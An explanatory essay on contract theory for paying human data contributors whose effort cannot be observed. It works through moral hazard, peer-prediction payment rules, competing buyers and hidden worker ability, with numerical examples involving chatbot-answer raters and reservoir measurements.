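# Paying data contributors for effort when their quality cannot be observed

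## The problem of paying for effort that cannot be seen

Survey firms, research groups and AI companies buy data from people, such as measurements, estimates, image labels and judgements of text. The buyer sees only the finished answer and usually cannot tell whether the person produced it with care. This problem belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay for performance when the payer cannot watch the work. Computer scientists have since adapted the theory to online labour platforms and to the people whose judgements train AI models.

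Suppose an AI company pays a rater a flat $0.30 each time she compares two chatbot answers to the same question and says which is better. Reading both properly takes time that she values at $0.20, and it leads her to the better answer 80% of the time. Clicking at random takes no time and is right half the time. (This assumes for now that one answer really is better, and that it is equally likely to be the first or the second.) She comes out $0.10 ahead if she reads and $0.30 ahead if she guesses. If the fee rises to $1.00, those figures become $0.80 and $1.00. She receives the fee either way, so guessing leaves her $0.20 better off however high the fee is. A higher flat fee may attract more raters, but they will still gain more by guessing.

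Many raters read carefully anyway, out of conscience or habit. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute many poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, without assuming bad intent. They still expect unmonitored raters to drift towards random answers that save effort, and a flat fee does nothing to prevent this.

### The basic terms

The company is the *principal*, the party that buys the data and sets the payment rule. The rater is a *contributor*, called an "agent" in contract theory and a "worker" in the crowdsourcing literature. Her *effort* is the careful reading, which only she observes. *Quality* is how informative her labels are, measured here by their chance of being right, which is either 80% or 50%. The company gains from the careful reading, but the rater has to do the work, and she decides whether to do it after the company has fixed the payment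 rule. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*.

The company cannot motivate careful work with a payment rule based on the rater's labels alone, such as paying more when she picks the second answer, because a careful rater and a guesser both pick the second answer half the time. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general condition, which goes back to Hermalin and Katz. A payment rule can bring about an action unless another action, or mix of actions, takes less effort and produces exactly the same distribution of outcomes. Here, guessing takes no effort and produces the same distribution of labels as careful work. *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2018) likewise shows that a lone worker reporting numerical estimates puts in the minimum effort, whatever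 the payment, if his pay can depend only on his own report. The company therefore needs something to compare the rater's label with, such as an estimate built from other people's data, another rater's label (the idea behind peer prediction), or an occasional "golden question" whose answer it already knows.

Suppose for simplicity that the company later learns which answer was better, so it can pay differently for right and wrong labels. The table shows the rater's expected gain per comparison, after subtracting the value of her time.

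| Payment rule | If she reads | If she guesses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.30 | Guesses |
| Flat $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 | Guesses |
| $0.70 if right, nothing if wrong | $0.36 | $0.35 | Reads |
| $0.35 if right, $0.35 fine if wrong | $0.01 | $0.00 | Reads |
| Nothing if right, $0.70 fine if wrong | −$0.34 | −$0.35 | Turns the job down |

A rule is *incentive-compatible* when the behaviour that the principal wants is also the contributor's best choice. Reading raises her chance of being right by 30 percentage points, so a right label must pay at least $0.20 / 0.30, or about $0.67, more than a wrong one. The last three rules in the table meet this condition. *Individual rationality* requires expected pay to cover her effort and whatever she could earn elsewhere (nothing, in this example), and the last rule does not meet this requirement. *Limited liability* means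 that pay cannot fall below a floor, usually zero. This excludes both rules with fines, which online platforms can rarely collect anyway.

Suppose a right label is worth $2.00 to the company and a wrong one is worth nothing. When she reads, a label is worth $1.60 on average. If the company could watch her read, it would pay $0.20 for the reading and keep $1.40 on average. This is the *first-best*, the best outcome when effort can be seen and dictated. With fines allowed, the company comes within a cent of it, because the $0.35 rule costs $0.21 on average. If pay cannot fall below zero, the cheapest rule that works is a bonus of about $0.67 for a right label. She then collects $0.53 on average for $0.20 of work, and the company keeps $1.07, which is $0.33 less than the first-best. This is the *second-best*, the best the company can do when it cannot see the effort.

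The gap can affect whether the company buys careful work at all, as well as how the money is divided. If a right label were worth only $1.00, careful reading would add $0.30 of value for $0.20 of time. But the company would keep only $0.27 after paying for care, against $0.50 from free guesses, so it would sensibly choose the guesses. In this example, careful reading is worth its cost but the company does better with guesses whenever a right label is worth between about $0.67 and $1.78.

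The calculation also assumes that the rater does not mind risk. Liu and colleagues assume that she does, so the company must also pay her for bearing risk, and hidden effort is costly to the company even when it can fine her.

The premium can be far larger than in this example. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) considers workers who check images for an auction website. Looking at an image takes $0.02 worth of time and always reveals whether it is obscene, as 5% of the images are. If the firm could see who looked, it would pay $0.02 per image. Since it cannot, it hires a second worker to judge the same image and pays only when the two agree. If the firm can impose unlimited fines, it can keep the cost close to $0.02 by checking very rarely and fining disagreement very heavily. Without fines, the wage alone must make looking worthwhile.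 A worker who approves every image without looking still agrees with a careful colleague 95% of the time, so looking raises his chance of being paid by only five percentage points. The wage must therefore be at least $0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40. With two workers, the firm pays $0.80 per image, forty times what it would pay if it could see who looked. It can reduce the cost to just under $0.10 per image by giving each worker ten images and making his pay depend on all of those that a second worker checks.

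Under the $0.70 bonus, the rater does best by reading no matter what other raters do, which makes reading a *dominant strategy*. Now suppose the company never learns the better answer and instead pays her $1.20 whenever her label matches that of a second rater with the same skill and costs. If the second rater reads, and their mistakes are independent, reading gives her a 68% chance of matching (both right 64%, both wrong 4%), while guessing gives her a 50% chance. Reading therefore raises her expected pay by about $0.22, slightly more than it costs her. If the second rater guesses, their labels match half the time whatever she does, so she should guess too. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which neither rater gains by changing alone. Both raters reading is one equilibrium, and both guessing is another. They earn more in an equilibrium where both always pick the first answer, match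 every time and collect $1.20 for no work. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, treat this effortless agreement as a central danger for any rule that rewards matching.

*Adverse selection* is a separate problem, which arises when the contributor knows something about herself before she signs that the company does not. Imagine another rater who is right only 70% of the time when she reads with care. Reading adds 20 percentage points to her chance of the $0.70 bonus, which is worth only $0.14 to her, so she guesses. A company that knew this could offer her a bonus above $1.00 or decline to hire her, but only she knows which kind of rater she is. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022) combines adverse selection with moral hazard, in a model where the principal sees neither the agent's action nor the agent's cost per unit of effort.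 Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in their basic model by assuming that everyone knows how each worker's accuracy responds to effort, which is a strong assumption for strangers hired online.

### Taking part, working hard, reporting honestly

A buyer of judgements may need a payment rule that gets people to accept the job, do it carefully, and report what they found. Economists have tended to study the last two goals separately. Dütting and colleagues describe contract design as the theory of incentives to exert effort, and mechanism design as the theory of incentives to report truthfully.

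Effort becomes an issue when contributors do not already hold the judgement they are asked for. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that earlier work on eliciting opinions dealt with people such as shoppers, who have already used a product and formed a view of it. They need a reason to write a review and to write it truthfully. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has no opinion until she reads them, and forming one is the part of the job that takes effort.

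A payment scheme that meets one requirement may fail the others. The flat $0.30 fee gets the rater to take part and gives her no reason to lie if she has read the answers, but it does not get her to read them. If she were bound by the $0.70 fine for a wrong label, she would read carefully and report her finding, since that is her best chance of avoiding the fine, but she would never accept those terms.

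A rater who has done the work can still gain by misreporting what she found. Under the $1.20 payment for matching a second rater, she might compare two answers about a medicine and notice that the more fluent one gives a dangerous dose. If she expects 70% of other raters to miss the error and choose the fluent answer, she can expect to earn $0.36 for choosing the answer she believes is better and $0.84 for choosing the one she believes is worse. The company wants careful reading, but the payment rewards her for predicting other raters' mistakes.

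Authors do not always try to secure participation, effort and honest reporting together, which matters when comparing their results. In the model of Cai and colleagues, a worker chooses whether to take part and how hard to work. The worker cannot lie, because the report is whatever the work produced. Dasgupta and Ghosh let the worker choose both the effort and the report, including a report that ignores or reverses what the worker found.

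### From effort to quality

A model of effort needs an assumption about how effort affects the data. In Cai and colleagues' model, a worker who exerts effort e returns the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ(e)², where σ(e) falls with effort at a diminishing rate. Dasgupta and Ghosh model yes-or-no judgements, where a worker's probability of being right rises from 1/2 at zero effort to a maximum at full effort that can differ between workers. Liu and colleagues describe a rater by a commitment rate η, the share of items she judges carefully, and assume she labels the rest by coin flip.

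The last two descriptions both apply in the opening example, where a rater who reads a share η of the comparisons and guesses the others is right with probability 0.5 + 0.3η overall. When no answer is right, only the commitment rate still has a meaning. Liu and colleagues chose it for that case, since two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers.

### How preference labels train a model

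The rater's statement of which answer is better is a *preference label*, and its main use is in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, people find it hard to give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. The developer therefore collects many comparisons and fits a reward model, a function r that assigns a score to any answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

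P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The chance that a rater prefers the first answer is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the two exponentiated scores, so only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 in its favor gives 80%. The developer chooses r to make the observed labels as probable as possible and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

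Careless labels distort the scores fitted to them. Suppose careful raters would prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time, but the actual raters flip a coin on half of their items. The observed share falls to 65%, and the fitted gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The better answer still scores higher, but by less than half the true margin. When the true margin is small, a modest sample may reverse the order. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though carelessness need not account for all of it. Raters who misreport to steer the model towards their own views pose a different problem, since the raters considered here care only about their pay and effort.

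## Paying by distance from what the other data predict

Numerical estimates are easier to pay for than preference labels because there is a true value, and careful people's estimates should be close to it and therefore to each other. A buyer that never learns the true value can still judge each estimate by its distance from what the others predict. Cai and colleagues base a payment rule on this idea, and under their assumptions the buyer does as well as if it could watch everyone work.

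In their model, a buyer wants to learn an unknown function f, such as the water level at each point along a river. It chooses some workers and sends worker i to a point xᵢ. The worker chooses an effort eᵢ, measured in money, and returns

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where the error εᵢ has mean zero and variance σᵢ(eᵢ)². The buyer fits an estimator, such as linear regression, to the reports and tries to minimize

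expected squared error of the estimate + λ × total expected pay.

The weight λ is how much extra squared error the buyer would accept to save a dollar. The buyer knows each function σᵢ but never learns f.

The buyer cannot do better than the first-best, because every worker must at least break even on average. It first calculates the efforts eᵢ* that it would dictate if it could, then sets the payments so that the workers choose those efforts themselves.

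### The payment rule

Worker i receives

pᵢ = cᵢ − dᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ)²

where mᵢ is the value at xᵢ that the buyer predicts from everyone's data except his. The base payment cᵢ and the penalty rate dᵢ are constants that the buyer announces in advance. The buyer leaves out the worker's own report because he could otherwise pull the prediction towards himself.

The gap between yᵢ and mᵢ combines the worker's own error with the error in the prediction. These are independent and his has mean zero, so the cross term in the squared gap averages out. This leaves

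expected pay = cᵢ − dᵢ[σᵢ(eᵢ)² + Gᵢ]

where Gᵢ is the expected squared error of the prediction. The worker controls only the first term in the brackets. If the others become careless, Gᵢ rises and he earns less, but he loses the same amount whatever effort he chooses. His best effort therefore does not depend on theirs.

To find that effort, take expected pay minus e, differentiate with respect to e and set the result to zero:

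−2dᵢσᵢ(e)σᵢ′(e) − 1 = 0.

The buyer wants the solution to be eᵢ*, so it sets

dᵢ = −1 / [2σᵢ(eᵢ*)σᵢ′(eᵢ*)].

This number is positive because σᵢ′, the slope of σᵢ with respect to effort, is negative. Because σᵢ falls at a diminishing rate, the worker's expected gain has a single peak, and eᵢ* is his unique dominant strategy.

The base payment does not affect his effort, so the buyer can use it to settle how much he earns. It sets

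cᵢ = eᵢ* + dᵢ[σᵢ(eᵢ*)² + Gᵢ*]

where Gᵢ* is the prediction's expected squared error when everyone else works as intended. The expected penalty cancels, and expected pay is exactly eᵢ*. The worker breaks even, and the buyer reaches the first-best.

Cai and colleagues compare this with a known result in contract theory, in which an employer who cannot see a worker's effort does as well as one who can. That employer observes the revenue the effort produces. Here the buyer never finds out how accurate its estimate was, so it uses the other workers' data in place of the outcome. *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (2019) reports a similar result for networks of sensors. If a stated condition holds, the buyer gets the effort it specifies from each chosen sensor and pays, on average, only the cost of that effort. If the condition fails, the buyer can still get the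 sensors' maximum effort at cost.

### Five workers and one number

The following example uses Cai and colleagues' formulas but is not from their paper. A water company wants to know how many inches a reservoir stands above or below its usual level for the date. It hires five workers to measure this and averages their reports. A dollar of effort pays for one reading with an error variance of 1, and each worker reports the average of his readings, so e dollars of effort give a variance of 1/e. The company sets λ = 0.01, which means it would pay $1 to reduce its expected squared error by 0.01.

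If every worker puts in effort e, the average of the five reports has variance 1/(5e) and the effort costs 5e in total. The company therefore minimizes

1/(5e) + 0.01 × 5e

and the minimum is at e = 2. Total pay is then $10 and the expected squared error is 0.1.

At e = 2, another dollar of effort reduces the variance of a worker's report at a rate of 1/e² = 0.25. For that reduction to save him a dollar in expected penalties, the penalty rate must be d = 4. His report has variance 0.5, and the average of the other four reports has variance 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the expected squared gap between them is 0.625 and the expected penalty is $2.50. The base payment covers his effort and the expected penalty, so c = 2 + 2.50 = $4.50.

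| Worker's effort | His error variance | Expected pay | Net gain if the others choose 2 | Net gain if the others choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.00 | $0 | −$1.00 | −$1.50 |
| $2 | 0.50 | $2 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| $4 | 0.25 | $3 | −$1.00 | −$1.50 |

The expected-pay column assumes that the other workers choose 2. A worker who takes one reading saves a dollar but loses two dollars of pay, and one who spends two extra dollars earns only one dollar more.

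The last column shows what happens when the other four workers drop to one reading each. The prediction's variance doubles to 0.25, and every worker's expected pay falls by $0.50. Taking two readings is still the fifth worker's best choice, but he now expects to lose $0.50 and would rather not have signed. Because he has a dominant strategy, he can choose his effort without thinking about the others, but to accept the job he must trust them to work.

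Each worker's variance has a weight of 1/25 in the variance of the average, and at λ = 0.01 the company values a one-unit reduction in squared error at $100. Reducing one worker's variance by one unit is therefore worth $4 to the company. With a penalty rate of 4, it also raises that worker's expected pay by $4. He chooses the effort the company wants because he receives the whole benefit of his extra accuracy. The same is true at the buyer's optimum whenever the estimator's expected squared error is a weighted sum of the workers' variances, as it is in linear regression.

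In this example, more effort means more readings, and the company wants ten of them. Two workers taking five each would do as well as five taking two each, but one worker taking all ten would leave the company with no other report to compare his with.

The company can also start from a fixed budget. With $5 to spend, it would aim for one reading from each worker, which requires d = 1 and c = $2.25. Its expected squared error would then be 0.2.

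### Which estimators qualify

Cai and colleagues prove their main theorem for estimators they call "well-behaved". The expected squared error of such an estimator depends on where the workers measured, where the buyer wants a prediction, and the workers' error variances, but not on the unknown function. The plain average qualifies because its expected squared error is 0.1 whether the reservoir is at its usual level or a foot above it. Linear and polynomial regression also qualify.

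Suppose the company instead shrinks its averages by 10% towards zero, as statisticians sometimes do to reduce the effect of noise. If the true level is θ, the expected squared error becomes 0.081 + 0.01θ², which the company cannot calculate without knowing θ. If the level is 12 inches from usual, the prediction is off by 1.2 inches on average, and this bias alone reduces each worker's expected pay by 4 × 1.2² = $5.76. The workers' best effort is still $2, but without knowing θ they can no longer tell whether the job is worth taking.

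Ridge regression, a common method that pulls its estimates towards zero, has the same problem. Cai and colleagues extend their rule to it when the measurement points are fixed in advance. The bias then doesn't depend on the workers' effort, so the buyer can ignore it when choosing effort levels. The buyer also adds to each payment the squared difference between the ridge prediction and an unbiased one, which cancels the unknown bias on average.

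The estimator must also work with one report missing. Fitting a straight line takes two points, so the buyer needs at least three workers. Cai and colleagues drop this requirement if everyone will later see the true value at the point the buyer wants to predict, because that value can serve as an extra, error-free report.

Finding the best plan can be very hard when the buyer chooses the points as well as the workers, and Cai and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard. But the payment rule can induce whatever efforts the buyer aims for, so a plan whose cost is within 10% of the minimum leaves the buyer within 10% of the first-best.

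### Testing the assumptions

The buyer must know how each worker's variance responds to effort. Suppose the company offers the same contract to a worker whose readings are twice as noisy as it believes, so that his variance is 2/e. His best effort is $2.83, and he expects to lose $1.66, so he declines. A worker whose readings are half as noisy as the company believes puts in $1.41 of effort and expects to keep $1.17 after costs. Both efforts are what the company would want from workers of that ability, because d reflects only the value of accuracy to the company. But the base payment is wrong for both workers, because the right amount depends on ability. A buyer who doesn't know workers' abilities will therefore overpay some and drive others away, a problem covered in the section "When ability and cost are also hidden".

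The workers' errors need to be independent because the payment rule cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose all five workers use gauges from the same faulty batch, and the fault adds the same unknown error, with variance 0.4, to every report. The shared error cancels when the company compares reports, so effort and pay do not change, but the company's expected squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If one worker noticed the fault and corrected his own gauge, his expected pay would fall from $2.00 to $0.40, because his more accurate report would be further from the others.

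Cai and colleagues also assume that workers care only about average pay and will accept a negative payment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a worker who does exactly what the company wants owes it money about 18% of the time. One time in twenty he owes more than $5.10, although the job pays $2 on average. Raising the base payment cannot rule out negative payments, because normal errors have no upper limit. Few people would take such a job just to break even on average. The section "Checks against known answers, and how a noisy score becomes pay" deals with pay floors and risk-averse workers.

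### Workers who choose what to report

Unlike the worker in Cai and colleagues' model, a real worker can write down any number he likes.

Suppose one of the five workers has kept records and knows, before measuring anything, that the level has mean 0 and variance 0.5 around its usual value. Cai and colleagues do not consider this case, but their formula can be applied to it. If he stays at home and reports 0, his report misses the true level by an expected squared distance of 0.5, and the other four workers' average misses it by 0.125. The expected squared gap between his report and their average is therefore 0.625, the same as if he had taken two readings, so he expects the same $2 in pay without spending anything.

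He could also measure and then adjust his report. If he spends $2 on readings, his best guess is halfway between his result and 0, and it has a variance of 0.25. Reporting that guess earns him $3 on average, for a net gain of $1. That is better than breaking even with an honest report but worse than the $2 he keeps by staying at home. No amount of measuring would leave him better off than staying at home, because the first small amount of effort would earn back only what it cost, and any further effort would earn back less than it cost.

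One such worker does little damage on average, because his free guess is as accurate as the measurement the company thought it was buying. The guess is least accurate when the reservoir is far from its usual level, which may be when the company most needs to know the level. The damage is much greater if all five workers have the records and report 0, because every gap is then zero and each worker collects the full $4.50. The company pays $22.50 for an estimate with an expected squared error of 0.5, when it had planned to pay $10 for one with an error of 0.1.

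If only one worker has the records and the company knows it, the company can make him measure by raising his penalty rate to 16 and his base payment to $8. He would then do best by spending $2 on readings, which would let him break even, whereas reporting 0 without measuring would lose him $2 on average. But he would report half of what he measured, so the company would also have to double his report. Both changes require the company to know what he knew before he started.

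Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, model a market in which contributors can collect less data than they agreed to and submit invented figures. They prove that no worthwhile payment scheme can make honest collection a dominant strategy, because if the other contributors have made up their data, a contributor can make up matching data for free. A buyer can at best hope for an equilibrium in which everyone is honest.

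Chen and colleagues' own scheme needs only two contributors. The one with the lowest costs collects nearly all the data, and the one with the second lowest collects a single data point, mainly to check the first. Their payments depend on how far apart their averages are. Total welfare falls short of the ideal only by the difference between the two contributors' costs of collecting one data point, and Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme has an equilibrium that does better.

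This does not solve the problem of the worker with old records. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody knows anything about the quantity in advance, and they judge each strategy by its expected payoff at the least favorable true value. Always reporting 0 does badly by that standard because the true value might be far from 0. A worker who knows that the true value is usually close to 0 has no reason to judge his options that way. Chen and colleagues expect their approach to adapt to contributors with prior beliefs, but they do not work out that case.

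### Several buyers for the same data

Data are easy to copy, so a worker can sell the same report to several buyers. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*, studied what happens when every buyer uses Cai and colleagues' payment rule. They assumed a particular exponential relationship between effort and accuracy, and dropped that assumption in a longer paper, *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019). In the longer paper, they also state that workers cannot alter their reports, so invented data are not a problem in what follows.

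A worker who has contracts with several buyers responds to the sum of the contracts' penalty rates and gives every buyer the same report. A buyer who offers a higher rate therefore improves its rivals' data as much as its own.

When several buyers use the same reports, the workers do too much, even though each buyer could leave the others to pay. Suppose a second water company with the same λ of 0.01 buys the same five reports, and neither company cares how well the other does. Reducing one worker's variance by one unit is worth $4 to each company, so the efficient total penalty rate is 8 and the efficient effort is √8, or about $2.83. But each company can gain at the other's expense. If the first company gets one worker to measure more carefully, it improves the average that the second company uses to judge the other four. The second company's contracts then pay those four more, so the first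 company can reduce its own base payments by the same amount and the workers will still break even.

In Westenbroek and colleagues' model, the size of this extra incentive depends on how much each worker's report counts in the predictions for the others. Here each prediction averages four reports, so a worker's variance has a weight of 1/16 in the prediction for each of his four colleagues, or 1/4 altogether. Each company's penalty rate a therefore satisfies

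a = 4 + a/4

which gives a ≈ 5.33. The two rates add up to about 10.67, and each worker spends about $3.27. With more companies, each one adds a quarter of every rival's penalty rate to its own. The table extends the example, counting total cost as the workers' effort plus the dollar value of all the companies' errors.

| Companies | Efficient effort per worker | Equilibrium effort per worker | Total cost above the minimum |
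|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 0% |
| 2 | $2.83 | $3.27 | 1% |
| 3 | $3.46 | $4.90 | 6% |
| 4 | $4.00 | $8.00 | 25% |
| 5 | $4.47 | No equilibrium | |

A second buyer does little harm here, but the waste grows quickly as more buyers join. With five buyers, each one's best response to the others' penalty rates is always to raise its own, so there is no set of rates at which they would all stop.

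Even when an equilibrium exists, the companies can divide the workers' pay in different ways. With two companies, each worker must receive $3.27 on average to break even. The companies might share this equally, or one might pay all of it and the other nothing on average. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a company that reduced its share would push the workers' pay below their costs. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that, when effort has no upper limit, the market has either no equilibrium or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many, they all have the same efforts and differ only in how the companies divide the pay. This can happen even with a single worker who sells to two companies. If effort has a maximum, an equilibrium always exists, but the workers' efforts may differ between equilibria.

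The equilibrium is efficient only if no worker's report affects the prediction used to judge another worker. That would remove the comparison the payment rule depends on, and Westenbroek and colleagues show that it cannot happen in linear regression when there are enough reports to define every payment. In an extreme example from their 2017 paper, two buyers each fit a straight line to the same two readings, one at the point 1 and the other anywhere between −1 and 1. When the second reading is at −1, neither reading affects the prediction for the other, and the outcome is efficient. As the second reading moves towards 1, the ratio of the total cost to the lowest possible cost grows without limit.

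Changing the payment formula may not settle who pays how much. *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods for Multiple-Principal, Multiple-Agent Problems with Non-Rivalrous Goods* (Wadhwa and Dong, 2020) considers a broad class of contracts that give each worker a single dominant effort level, including contracts that check reports against questions of known quality. It again finds infinitely many equilibria. Neither of the two standard methods for narrowing them down, variational equilibrium and normalized equilibrium, yields a single division of the bill.

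## When ability and cost are also hidden

The water company could set the right payments only because it knew how much accuracy each worker gets from a dollar of effort. Cai and colleagues and Westenbroek and colleagues both assume that the buyer knows this and that only effort is hidden. But a company may not know how skilled its workers are or how much they value their time.

Suppose that e dollars of effort give a worker an error variance of k/e, and that only he knows k. The company assumes that k is 1 and offers him the contract from the five-worker example, with a penalty rate of 4 and a base payment of $4.50. If the other four workers do what the company expects, his expected gain after costs is

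4.50 − 4(k/e + 0.125) − e = 4 − 4k/e − e.

His best effort is 2√k, which leaves him with 4 − 4√k.

| Worker's k | Best effort | Error variance | Expected pay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1 | 0.25 | $3 | $2 |
| 1 | $2 | 0.50 | $2 | $0 |
| 4 | $4 | 1.00 | $0 | −$4 |

The able worker, with k = 0.25, collects $3 for $1 of effort. The less able worker, with k = 4, would put in $4 of effort and be paid nothing on average, so he declines. The company could keep him by raising the base payment to $8.50, but it cannot tell the workers apart, so the able worker would get the raise too and keep $6 after subtracting his effort. If the company cut the base payment to $2.50, the able worker would break even and everyone with a higher k would leave.

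Losing the less able worker does not always matter. Here he would cost the company $4, and his report would reduce the expected squared error of the average from 0.125 to 0.12, which is worth only $0.50. Losing him would matter more if he were the only person who could reach one end of a river the company wanted to map. *Resource Allocation for Statistical Estimation* (2014) finds that a buyer should sometimes put more resources into lower-quality sources and sometimes into better ones. This result assumes the buyer knows how each source's noise responds to resources, and a buyer without that knowledge cannot tell which sources to favor.

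His departure also affects the workers who stay. The company can now compare each remaining worker's report with only three others, so the variance of the prediction rises from 0.125 to 0.167 and each worker expects to lose $0.17. If they know he has gone, they will leave too unless the company raises the base payment.

### Asking workers about themselves

*Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* points out that if the company paid workers more for reporting greater accuracy, everyone would claim high accuracy, whatever effort they had made. Under the paper's scheme, each contributor instead reports a measurement and a best estimate that combines it with what everyone knew beforehand. If the expected value was zero, reporting a measurement of 10 and a best estimate of 8 implies that the measurement's error variance is a quarter of the prior variance. The payments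 make honest answers an equilibrium. The answers then show how accurate a measurement is, but they don't solve the problem of hidden ability, because the buyer still needs to know every contributor's cost function.

A menu of contracts can get workers to reveal their ability through the contract they choose. Suppose four workers have a k of 1, as before, but a regulator requires a fifth reading, and the only worker available for it has a k of either 0.25 or 4. The company offers him two contracts.

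| Contract | Base payment | Penalty rate | Able worker's net gain | Less able worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $5.50 | 4 | $3 | −$3 |
| Lenient | $4.125 | 1 | $3 | $0 |

An extra cent on the strict contract is enough to make the able worker choose it, while the less able worker takes the lenient one. Compared with a single contract that both would accept, with a base payment of $8.50 and a penalty rate of 4, the menu reduces the able worker's surplus from $6 to $3. But the less able worker now spends $2 instead of $4 and produces a worse report, which costs the company $4 in accuracy and saves it $2 in pay. The menu is therefore the better choice if the worker has more than a 40% chance of being able.

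To design the menu, the company must know which values of k are possible and how likely each is. It also cannot eliminate the able worker's surplus while keeping the less able worker, because the able worker could take the lenient contract. Asking the worker to state his k, and giving him the contract meant for that k, would have the same effect as showing him the menu.

### Buying data that people already have

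Private costs are easier to handle when the quality of the data is fixed. Chen and Zheng (2018), in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, consider an analyst who wants to estimate a population average, such as monthly workout time. Each person can withhold their true figure but not fake it, and has a private cost of supplying it. People with fitness trackers can supply it with little effort and may also exercise more, so an analyst who offered a low fixed price would get a biased sample.

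For example, suppose 100 people have fitness trackers, exercise for 50 minutes a day and would report their figure for $1. Another 100 have no tracker, exercise for 10 minutes a day and would need $4 to report theirs. The true average is 30 minutes. A price of $2 attracts only the tracker owners and gives an estimate of 50 minutes, while a price of $4 attracts everyone and costs $800.

The analyst can do better by letting each person choose between a certain sale at $1.75 and a one-in-four chance of a sale at $4. The tracker owners gain $0.75 on average either way, so an extra cent for the certain sale would make them choose it. The others would lose money selling at $1.75, so they accept only the one-in-four chance. The analyst buys 100 figures at $1.75 and about 25 at $4, for a total of about $275. Counting each of those 25 figures four times gives an average of 30 again. The estimate is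 noisier than one from a full survey, but it is not biased.

The general method is to buy each person's data with a probability that depends on the cost they report, and to divide each purchased figure by that probability. According to Chen and Zheng, *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (2017) finds the probabilities that minimize the estimate's worst-case variance within a budget. This requires the analyst to know the distribution of costs, which must meet a regularity condition.

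Chen and Zheng's method does not require the analyst to know that distribution. People arrive in random order, and the analyst treats the costs reported so far as the distribution when making the next offer. Early arrivals get a larger share of the budget because the analyst knows least at the start. Each person appears only once, so lying about their cost could change other people's offers but would not improve the offer they receive. The estimate is unbiased, and its worst-case variance is within a constant factor of the best that an analyst who knew the distribution could achieve.

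These results cover the cost of revealing data, but not the cost of producing good data. If the survey respondents could invent their figures, all 200 could take the $1.75 and write down any number. An AI company that bought preference labels from the lowest bidders would have the same problem, because a rater who guesses skips the work of reading and can accept less money than one who reads.

### Learning what to pay

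*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) studies how to pay for good data when workers' effort, ability and costs are all hidden. The requester starts out knowing nothing about the mix of workers. In each round, it posts a contract, and a randomly drawn worker decides whether to accept it and how hard to work. The requester then sees the quality of the result, pays accordingly and can change the contract for the next worker.

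Suppose the requester grades finished work as either acceptable or good. A contract then consists of two numbers, the payment for acceptable work and the extra payment for good work, and the possible contracts form a square. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticZooming, searches the square as follows:

1. It starts by treating the whole square as one region.
2. In each round, it picks the region with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. It then posts either the least generous or the most generous contract in that region, at random.
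3. It uses the results to limit how much profit could vary within the region. Higher rewards for quality never reduce the average value of the work or the average payment. No contract in the region can therefore do better than the value obtained under the most generous contract at the price of the least generous one.
4. Once this possible variation is large compared with the sampling error, it divides the region into four and continues with the smaller regions.

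The algorithm therefore searches closely only where good contracts might be. Ho and colleagues compare its total profit over T rounds with that of the best single contract on a list chosen in advance. The shortfall grows no faster than T^((w+1)/(w+2)), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, where w measures how hard the near-best contracts are to narrow down, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If w is 1, running a thousand times as many rounds lowers the upper bound on that average about tenfold, ignoring the logarithm.

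The guarantee holds even if workers are not perfectly rational, as long as a larger reward for reaching a given grade makes work of at least that grade more likely. But the requester must be able to see quality. When checking the work would be as hard as doing it, Ho and colleagues suggest including items with known answers. The algorithm looks for the best single contract for everyone, so able workers still keep a surplus and some less able ones may decline.

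In *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), Liu and Chen learn a price without known answers by scoring workers against one another. Their method also has a bounded shortfall, and workers report only their answers. In the equilibrium that is best for workers, they use a threshold rule to decide when to exert effort and report honestly. *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* notes that earlier work on learning payments in this way was limited to yes-or-no tasks with one level of effort above zero.

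### Telling an idle worker from an unable one

The requester in Ho and colleagues' model learns how the pool of workers responds to pay, but never what a particular worker can do. Poor work alone would not reveal a worker's ability, because a report with an error variance of 1 could come from a worker with k = 1 who spent $1 or from one with k = 4 who spent $4.

Observing a worker repeatedly helps measure his accuracy. If errors follow a normal distribution, 20 reports are typically enough to estimate the average squared gap between his reports and the others' average to within about a third. But his variance depends only on the ratio of k to e, so even measuring that variance perfectly would not separate ability from effort.

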